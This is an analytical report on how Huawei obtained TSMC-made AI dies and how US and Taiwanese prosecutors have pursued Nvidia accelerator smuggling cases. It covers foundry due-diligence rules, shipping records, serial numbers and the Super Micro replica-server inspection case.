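Part of the conflict can be resolved because a die may be made long before the accelerator that contains it. Unpackaged dies can be stored, and Patel and colleagues describe a "die bank" that Huawei built up from TSMC and drew on through 2024 and 2025. They say the same die works in both the 910B and the 910C. In September 2025 they expected the bank to run out within nine months. If Huawei had a large stock from 2023 and 2024, TSMC dies should have turned up in new 910Cs in 2025, so the October finding is not evidence that TSMC kept making the dies after it suspended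 Sophgo.

It is less clear who made the dies in the earliest units. According to Bloomberg, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, spotted the 910B in server products as early as 2022, a year before the purchases described in Moolenaar's letter. Those first dies might have come from a TSMC run before the ban, from earlier orders through an intermediary, or from SMIC. If SMIC made them, the people who attributed the photographed die to SMIC may have been right about that die, though for poor reasons. A cross-section of a card known to date from 2022 would answer much of this question.

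Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also believe that Huawei has been using shell companies to get networking chips made at TSMC, and that TSMC made Huawei's data-centre processor, the Kunpeng 930, on a 5 nm process. They say there is ample evidence that Huawei still uses shell companies but do not present it, so this allegation is much weaker than the case against Sophgo, where a teardown and an order reportedly match. If they are right, suspending one customer did not stop Huawei from getting chips made at TSMC.

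### How many dies Huawei obtained

TechInsights could open a hundred accelerators and still not know how many Huawei had. Finding the total requires production records, an informant or a calculation from other quantities.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC-made dies. It attributed the number to government officials, so its accuracy depends on their information. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had "likely" ended up with Huawei. Reuters doesn't explain how he reached that number. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million and refer to earlier SemiAnalysis work for the details. Moolenaar's letter gives the number as "millions", but it cites SemiAnalysis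 and so adds no independent support. Heim's number is so close to SemiAnalysis's that they may also share a source.

The estimates also count slightly different things. Heim's covers what TSMC made, with a judgement about where it went, while the other two cover what Huawei has or received. This difference, or different cutoff dates, could explain some of the gap between 2 million and 2.9 million.

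Wafer counts offer a way to check whether such numbers are plausible. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 complete dies of the 910B's size, so 2 million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers, and 2.9 million at least 36,000. The actual wafer counts would be higher because some dies on each wafer are defective, and large dies are especially likely to be.

The reported size of the possible fine offers a second check. Reuters' sources spoke of a penalty of $1 billion or more under a rule that allows up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies transactions worth at least $500 million. If we assume a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, that minimum would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. Getting 2.9 million good dies would require a yield of 72%, and getting 2 million would require 50%. Neither yield is absurd, so the fine supports a total in the millions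 but doesn't favour either estimate.

Huawei's output of finished accelerators doesn't settle the size of its die bank either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. At two dies for each 910C, the 2025 shipments would use about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 shipments would use between 0.5 and 0.76 million, depending on how many were 910Cs, which brings the two-year total to 2.0 to 2.2 million. That total fits either a bank of 2.9 million, with some left over for 2026, or a bank of 2 million topped up with dies from SMIC.

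TSMC must know how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo, so its records could replace all of these estimates except the share that reached Huawei. For now, "two to three million" dies is about as precise as the public evidence allows. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 would have been far lower without them.

### The penalty that has not appeared

The Commerce Department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, according to Reuters' sources. A case could rest on either of two US rules. One bars TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and the other bars it from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. The chip's design and the customer's address would be enough to show a breach of the second rule, even if no die were traced to Huawei. Heim made essentially this argument when he said that the chip was plainly meant for AI, so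 TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China.

TSMC's defence is that a foundry has a limited view of who uses its products. This answers the charge about Huawei better than the one about China, because a foundry can see how large a die is and what kind of circuit it carries, even though it can't see where the die will end up.

Commerce usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. As of April 2025, the department had taken no public action against TSMC, and no charging letter or fine appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of public action is only weak evidence that the matter is over, because the department does not say whether an investigation is open.

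If a settlement comes, it may be well below the $1 billion legal maximum. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, about 27% of their value. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei, or 50% (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). Applied to $500 million of wafers, those ratios would give fines of roughly $135 million to $250 million, though two settlements are limited evidence.

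### What foundries must now check

The government changed the rules for foundries much faster than it resolved the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) appeared on 16 January, three months after news of the teardown. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the rule directly to the diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei.

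This rule created the presumption that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre accelerators. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome it. In one, an "approved" or "authorised" chip designer attests that the chip's performance is below the limits. The other two depend on a check by the foundry or by a packaging company on a BIS list. The clearest account of these two is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The packaging company had to verify that the finished chip contained fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.

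Sophgo's order would probably have failed that test. A die of 666 square millimetres reaches 30 billion transistors at an average density of 45 million per square millimetre, about half the maximum density of TSMC's N7 process. Transistor count is also sensible to check because a manufacturer can estimate it from the layout, without relying on what the customer says the chip is for.

Designers without approved status could apply for it and count as authorised in the meantime. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that this interim status brings extra requirements, including quarterly reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may remain authorised for 180 days.

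For a while it was unclear how much of this still applied. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate and much broader set of controls from the same week in January. Moolenaar warned in his letter that a foundry might conclude from this that it could again ship unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the due diligence. He said many in the industry already took the stricter view that the due diligence was still required, and he asked BIS to confirm it.

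The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption about foundries and makes it harder to overcome. According to Morrison Foerster, the ways to overcome it now depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The stricter treatment covers China, Russia and other countries of concern, and the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, for which the rule newly requires accelerator licences.

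| Way to overcome the presumption | From January 2025 | From November 2026, if the designer or its parent is in a listed country |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer attests to the chip's performance | Open | Open |
| The foundry verifies the chip itself | Open | Closed |
| An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count | Open | Closed |

The remaining route is of little use to mainland Chinese designers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the US list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese firm, so these designers need an export licence unless an exception applies. According to two people familiar with the matter, TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a licence. Without one, Chinese designers can generally use only the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes,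 and only for chips that need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

Another of Reuters' sources said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect. So two years after the teardown, a foundry could still clear a Chinese customer's advanced design using its own technical checks. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes the change as an end to assuming a design's performance from the customer's specifications.

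The new rule would have stopped an order like Sophgo's at the outset, because Sophgo was openly a Chinese company and nobody would have needed to recognise the circuit. But the rule also burdens Chinese designers of ordinary phone, television and car chips, whose products get the same presumption. It burdens small designers in the five added countries too, who had relied on the foundry and packaging checks because they lacked approved status.

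A customer that hides its owners is a harder problem. Designers elsewhere can still rely on the foundry's own check, so the rule works only if TSMC can find out who is behind an order. In new guidance, TSMC asks staff to look at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The guidance also covers orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States.

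## Shipping records and serial numbers in smuggling prosecutions

Hidden buyers are also the main problem in the smuggling of finished Nvidia accelerators. US prosecutors concentrate on where the goods were going and what the sellers knew. They have brought at least six such cases since August 2025. Faked serial numbers are central to the charges in one case, against three men affiliated with Super Micro. The other five rest mainly on trade documents, payments and messages.

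### What prosecutors have to prove

The main charge in these cases is a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Prosecutors must prove that sending the item to its destination required a licence, that nobody had one, and that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing the conduct was illegal. Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, and of money laundering where they can trace the payments. Knowingly filing false export information is a separate crime.

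To show that an item was controlled, prosecutors need to know its model. BIS gives each type of controlled product a classification number based on its technical characteristics. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS agent, lists the numbers for the H100, the H200 and several other Nvidia products. An invoice, a part number or a look inside the box can therefore be enough to show that an item was controlled. Prosecutors don't need the serial number for this, because every H100 has the same classification.

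The lack of a licence is usually easy to prove, because BIS issues the licences and can search its files for the people and companies involved.

Purchase orders and end-user statements record the buyer's claimed destination. Export filings, bills of lading and air waybills document the legs of the chips' journey, and bank transfers can be traced to whoever paid. If the stated user is in Thailand but the money came from Shenzhen, prosecutors have evidence of both diversion and deceit.

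Wilfulness is often the hardest element to prove, because a trader can claim that a customer lied. Prosecutors rebut this mostly with messages. A signed end-user statement is weak evidence of where the goods went, but it becomes strong evidence of intent once a message shows that the signer knew it was false.

A serial number has a narrower use, which is to show that a unit in an agent's hands is the same one a particular supplier sold. It can do this even if every document in between is forged, but the agent needs both the unit and the supplier's records.

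### The Houston case

The best-documented prosecution is Operation Gatekeeper in Houston. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, two more men were in custody, and the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

The Wire China reconstructed Alan Hao Hsu's purchases from court papers. Through his company, Hao Global, Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. In October 2024 he bought 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that connect up to eight accelerators, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that they were for an American user, although the buyer was in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Hong Kong via Singapore.

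Hsu's second order was for 300 baseboards at $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. On 15 January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. The matching payments are good evidence of who the real customer was, and the banks would have had records of them even if nobody had found the goods.

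BIS agents stopped the first part of this order in Atlanta in February. According to CyberScoop, the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". It is not clear whether the agents stopped the shipment because of these errors or noticed them afterwards.

On 10 May a source told agents about pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later an undercover agent watched workers there cover Nvidia's labels with new ones. The new labels carried the brand name "SANDKYAN", which agents could not connect to any real company. They listed the goods as an "Adapter Group" and had new product numbers, barcodes and serial numbers. One worker told the agent that the change was for "export purposes".

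Agents then searched the government's export database for filings by a New York shipping company that had handled earlier consignments from the same source. Since March, the company had been declaring exports of "adapters" to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, marking them as needing no licence and leaving the classification blank. The exporter named in the filings had given the address of a Colorado co-working space, where nobody had heard of it.

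A bill of lading from March covered three pallets addressed to the Hong Kong logistics company, and the accompanying papers listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Nobody had opened the pallets, so Fox's belief that they held Nvidia accelerators depends on that description. The inference is still reasonable, because workers at the warehouse had covered Nvidia's identifiers with the same invented name, which also appeared on hundreds of preprinted labels later sent from Hong Kong to an office in Virginia.

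But the filings helped only people who already knew where to look. Thousands of honest companies ship adapters, and these filings had attracted no reported attention for two months. The agents could find them only after the warehouse had led to the shipping company.

The goods BIS detained, worth about $30.3 million, included 23 baseboards whose part and model it could not determine "due to label modifications". Prosecutors therefore lacked a simple proof that those boards were export-controlled.

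The smugglers' own paperwork may have supplied the missing information. They believed the undercover agent had stolen the goods, so they offered $1 million for their return and sent six people to inspect the goods first. The inspectors carried an inventory, which can be compared with the government's count.

| The inspectors' inventory | The BIS count |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
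| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 unidentified baseboards |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of H200s, ten to a box |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 servers |

The two lists match in every row if the 23 unidentified boards are A100s and the "motherboards" are servers. Fox does not draw this conclusion, but such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Agents had little need for serial numbers to trace another 85 A100s, because an employee of a Virginia technology company was cooperating with them. He photographed the boxes in the company's office, supplied the bill of lading, and handed over the Nvidia labels he had been told to remove. Agents followed the shipment to a warehouse in New Jersey, where the papers listed a German buyer. After their visit, the papers listed a Taiwanese buyer instead. On 10 June the agents opened all 26 boxes and found the accelerators, worth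 about $663,000.

The labels might have let investigators match each unit to the original seller's records, but Fox describes no such match. They may still have made one, since Fox notes that the affidavit contains only enough to establish probable cause, which is far less than prosecutors need at trial.

The two men in custody are Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. In *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit against Gong, O'Neill (2025) alleges that Gong hired the people who changed the labels. One of them told agents he had changed labels for Gong four or five times. Yuan, who ran the Virginia company, allegedly arranged the inspection and helped plan a false account of the purchase after BIS detained the goods.

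Messages from that planning show that a forged chain of custody is hard to complete, because forgers control their own invoices but not the dates and amounts in the records of banks, carriers and suppliers. The participants worried that one company named in the paperwork was a shell, that contracts and invoices were missing, and that bank records could lead BIS to a firm in Singapore. Yuan objected that the "time is wrong" on some documents.

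### The disputed evidence

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), the defence argued that more information about Trump's deliberations might help prove a defendant's innocence. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications. He had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they didn't.

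Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. They have also maintained that nobody had licensed these exports at the time of the alleged scheme in 2025, regardless of what the president said later. On 15 June the judge withdrew his demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Better identification of the chips would not have resolved the argument, which was about the law and the defendants' state of mind.

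EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions "one decision excluding key evidence" among five prosecutions but does not identify the case or the evidence. The Houston order does not fit that description, because it concerned what prosecutors had to disclose to the defence rather than what they could use at trial.

The importance of such a ruling would depend on what the judge excluded. If it was an end-user certificate, prosecutors could often get similar information from the supplier or the bank. Messages are harder to replace, because shipping records can show that goods moved without showing that a defendant knew where they were going. Until someone identifies the decision, it is not evidence of how readily courts accept serial numbers or shipping records.

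### Payments and routes in Tampa and Los Angeles

In Tampa, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and others bought accelerators through Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 400 A100s allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped an attempt to export ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another to export 50 separate H200s.

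The wire transfers are the clearest link to China. The group received over $3.89 million from China, according to the Justice Department, which is roughly what the A100s would have cost. Agents in Houston valued their 85 A100s at about $7,800 each, and 400 at that price would cost $3.1 million. Ten of the 18 counts against Ho concern money laundering, which suggests that much of the case depends on bank records.

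American agents cannot read the serial numbers of the 400 A100s if those chips are in China. The government wants to confiscate the 50 H200s, and serial numbers would be a natural way to identify them. That would help the court dispose of the H200s, but investigators already had those chips.

In the earliest case, agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. The Justice Department accuses them of breaking the export law between October 2022 and July 2025 through ALX Solutions, their company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* describes 21 shipments, many through Singapore or Malaysia, which the company allegedly declared as ordinary video cards that needed no licence.

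An inspector can disprove such a declaration just by opening the box and recognising the model. Choosing which box to open is harder, and a serial number on a part inside does not help with that.

In the newest case, which is much larger, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the San Gabriel Valley, on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment and quoted FBI official Roman Rozhavsky, who alleged that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. That allegation is more serious than one of diversion to a Chinese company, and the announcement did not give the evidence for it.

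Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, describes a route through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, traces the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and reports that $176 million moved through wire payments. That is a little under 60% of the alleged value of the goods. The rest may have moved another way, or investigators may not have traced it yet.

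### Orders that never shipped

Prosecutors can bring a conspiracy case without any goods, because the charge requires an agreement to break the law and the plan need not succeed. In March 2026 they charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiracy over two orders that fell through.

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the first order. In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million towards the price.

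The order began to fail during a compliance review, when English asked the hardware company to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email. The company replied that Zheng's business was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. In April 2024, English tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, again with a signed certificate, and that deal also failed.

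Most of the evidence of intent comes from messages. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", the three men allegedly discussed what the chips would sell for in China. According to prosecutors' court filings, Zheng told Kelly to remove every reference to China from a draft message seeking new partners because it would draw the government's attention. He added that "no one can hold it as evidence" if they only talked about it.

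There were no delivered servers to trace. The suppliers caught the problem by comparing the buyer's story with who was on the emails and what they could find in Thailand. According to Gerut, prosecutors had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges. The three men are presumed innocent.

### Cases under other countries' laws

Breaking US export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so on 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors Office charged nine people under domestic law. Eight of them are charged with breach of trust and document forgery, and three with embezzlement (Mills, 2026, *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*).

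The case concerns 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors allege that 74 reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan. Taiwanese authorities stopped the other 56 at the border. The supposed user, a company called Flying Tiger, had allegedly leased far too little data-centre space to hold the machines.

Nvidia and Super Micro both required an in-person visit for orders of more than eight units. Prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and a Super Micro employee took unsuspecting colleagues to a data centre and hid the lack of space from them. Comparing the lease with the size of the order could have exposed the problem before any servers shipped. The visitors could not have checked the servers' serial numbers at the data centre, because the visit was meant to approve the sale.

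Singapore took a similar legal approach in February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors in a fraud case mainly have to prove the lie told to the supplier, so they may be able to win without establishing where the chips are now. That makes the charge easier to prove, but the public would also learn less about diversion from a conviction.

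### What opens a case and what confirms it

The table sets out what is publicly known about the US and Taiwanese cases.

| Case | How it came to light | Main link to China | Role of serial numbers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa: Ho, Li and others | Unclear | $3.89 million in wire transfers from China | None reported | Indicted in November 2025; the government seeks to confiscate 50 H200s |
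| Houston: Hsu, Gong and Yuan | Shipment stopped in Atlanta, then information about a warehouse | Payments, shipping papers and messages | Workers covered the originals; no match reported | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial in June 2026 |
| Los Angeles: Geng and Yang | Unclear | Alleged shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | None reported | Charged in August 2025 |
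| Zheng, Kelly and English | Unclear, but suppliers had already questioned the first order | Messages about buyers and prices in China | None, since nothing shipped | Charged in March 2026 |
| Los Angeles: Lui | Unclear | Alleged route through Malaysia; $176 million in wire payments | None reported | Indicted and arrested in October 2026 |
| Keelung: nine people | Unclear | Alleged rerouting of 74 servers, partly through Indonesia and Japan | None reported | Indicted in August 2026 |

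Authorities have revealed little about how most of these investigations began, so any pattern is tentative. Only the Houston case has a detailed account. It began with a stopped shipment and a human source, and investigators then used export filings, bank records and messages to connect other shipments and people to the case. Nobody has reported that any of the six investigations began with a serial number.

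The reason is partly practical. Nobody can read the serial numbers on accelerators in a sealed box, and American agents cannot get to accelerators that have reached a data centre in China. Agents can therefore check only goods seized on the way, and by then they usually know roughly what the goods are and who owns them. In a case like Houston's, a serial number would mainly confirm which supplier sold the unit.

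Serial numbers could be more useful if someone found diverted hardware before there was a suspect. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example. The server maker Gigabyte said it had traced servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia but did not know how they had reached China. Gigabyte's method is not public, though looking up serial numbers in its sales records would be the obvious one. The result gave investigators a first buyer to question.

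Public charges are also a biased sample. Prosecutors choose cases they think they can prove, and a case is easier to prove with an informant and a group chat than with a server and a list of its former owners. Serial numbers may therefore have produced leads that never became prosecutions, but this is a guess, and the court record doesn't support a stronger claim about their usefulness.

### Nvidia's checks and their critics

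To trace a serial number to a customer, investigators need the manufacturer or server builder to look it up in its records. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It also told The Wire China that it sells mainly to well-known partners, who work with it to keep sales legal, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

The Zheng case offers some support for the first claim. Prosecutors do not name the chip maker that tried and failed to verify the Thai buyer, but Gerut identifies the chips as Nvidia's. The chip maker checked before delivery, when the sale could still be prevented. The hardware company also deserves credit because it had already questioned Zheng's presence on the emails.

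Lenovo, not Nvidia, sold the baseboards in the Houston case. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances in what looked like an ordinary domestic sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and still depend on the server builder's checks. He asked whether Lenovo should have done more. The court papers do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

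The Taiwanese allegations are more awkward for Nvidia because prosecutors describe its own manager as the central figure. A company that requires site visits for every large order can still be deceived if the person reporting on the visit is part of the plan. A second visit by staff who don't stand to gain from the sale would be a better safeguard. Mills cites reports that Nvidia has since cut more than half of the names on its list of approved customers in Asia.

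Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, reported in October that US officials had pointed out gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, Nvidia said it would create a compliance post reporting to its chief executive and board.

The government's conduct is also in dispute. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports on a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. After Nvidia's lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, investigators were told to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. The department has not said who gave the instruction.

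Such a restriction could slow tracing, because an agent who finds a serial number may need to ask the manufacturer who bought the unit. The goods may move while the agent waits for approval. The restriction may have an innocent explanation, since agencies often route contact with a major company through one office.

In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a broader accusation, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed smuggling investigations. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators turned to the FBI instead. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the number of prosecutions reflects the department's choices as well as the amount of smuggling.

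### A licence for the first leg

Until November 2026, an exporter could send accelerators to Malaysia or Thailand without a licence if they were going to stay there. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that appeared valid when they left the United States. To prove a violation, prosecutors had to show that the true destination was China.

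Under the five-country licence rule, which Commerce announced on 16 November, an unlicensed shipment to Kuala Lumpur can now be a violation in itself, unless the buyer is an exempt US-headquartered company. Prosecutors can prove the violation with the chip's model, the export filing and a search of BIS's licence files, without tracing the goods beyond Kuala Lumpur, but they still have to prove that it was wilful.

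The rule also creates a record of the intended user before the servers leave the United States, which gives officials time to question a new company that places an implausibly large order. Later, inspectors can compare the licence with what they find at the site.

Most routes in these cases ran through at least one of the five countries. The Tampa defendants allegedly used Malaysia and Thailand, Lui allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore, and the buyers in the Zheng case were supposedly Thai. But the Houston papers also named Canada, Germany, Taiwan and Australia, and some of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Japan. Smugglers could reroute shipments through countries like these, where the rule adds no new licence requirement.

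The exemption for American buyers is another weak point. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both nominally American companies, so BIS will need to find out who controls a buyer before relying on its address. A licence requirement also doesn't stop an exporter who describes accelerators as adapters, because customs officers would still need a reason to open the box.

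## When inspectors check serial numbers: the Super Micro case

The most direct way to check whether AI accelerators are still where they were delivered is to visit the site. Government officials make such visits, known as post-shipment verifications, and sellers audit their customers in a similar way. In the case against three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, prosecutors allege that conspirators staged replica servers for both kinds of visit.

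### What a matching serial number proves

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an on-site inspection should run. Before the visit, the company hands over its export licence, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers. It names the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then count the units, read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare the results with what the company has reported to BIS. They take photographs that record the time and place. They report any discrepancy, which may lead to another visit or affect licence renewal.

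The inspectors should pick serial numbers from the list and ask to see those machines. If they instead pick machines from the floor and look them up on the list, they will check only machines that are present and can't discover that any are missing.

A match shows that a label with the right number was in the building that day. To conclude that the accelerators were there too, an inspector has to assume that the label is still on its original server, that the server is real and that nobody has taken the accelerators out. The list also has to be reliable. If it comes only from the company under inspection, it will match whatever the company has put on the shelves. Even after a flawless inspection, the owner could ship the servers elsewhere a week later.

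Even without a list, inspectors can tell that somebody has probably broken the rules if a site is supposed to hold a very large number of chips but the building could not house them, as Avellar and Grunewald point out.

### The servers sold to Company-1

The case is *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe him as general manager, while the company describes him as a sales manager in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

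In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarised the indictment in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly took this route without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025.

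As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

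The compliance team counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* quotes prosecutors alleging that one of the company's auditors was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense".

Even if every server they counted had been genuine, auditors who knew the sales total could have asked where the others were, without reading any labels. In the Zheng case, a buyer ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. At twice the price, which is plausible for machines with newer chips, it would buy about 5,500. The auditors would then have counted between a fifth and two-fifths of what Company-1 bought. The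 rest may have been supposed to be in other buildings, and some orders may have come after August.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to verify Company-1's purchases, and the conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates a recording of this work to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

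Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the stickers came off the real servers or were copies. If they were originals, an investigator who later found the real servers in China would have no labels to read and would have to rely on the serial numbers in their firmware. If they were copies, two machines carry the same number, which would be strong evidence of fraud once somebody compared them. The officer in the warehouse could see only one machine of each pair, so a duplicate sticker would have looked the same to him as an original.

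The Next Web also cites an earlier accusation, reported by Tom's Hardware, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then sent the chips on. That accusation has much less public evidence behind it than the Super Micro indictment.

### What the cameras and messages added

Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first exposed the scheme. The holds on shipments show that Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1, but an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought they had apparently not detected the scheme.

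It is also unclear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce officer, because prosecutors describe only an "attempt to pass" the inspection. They filed the indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, less than three months after the inspection. That is quick for a case of this size, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer visited, but the visit may equally have prompted the investigation.

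The strongest evidence made public so far is camera footage and messages. Surveillance cameras recorded two people, whom prosecutors identify as Sun and the other broker, preparing the replicas. The serial number sticker on a replica would at most help to establish which missing server the replica stood in for. It can't show who attached it or when, as the footage allegedly does. In encrypted messages, the defendants and others allegedly discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from compliance staff and US authorities.

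Prosecutors now also have a defendant, Sun, who has agreed to cooperate if asked. He first pleaded not guilty (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*), but changed his plea on 8 October 2026 (Reuters via AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice.

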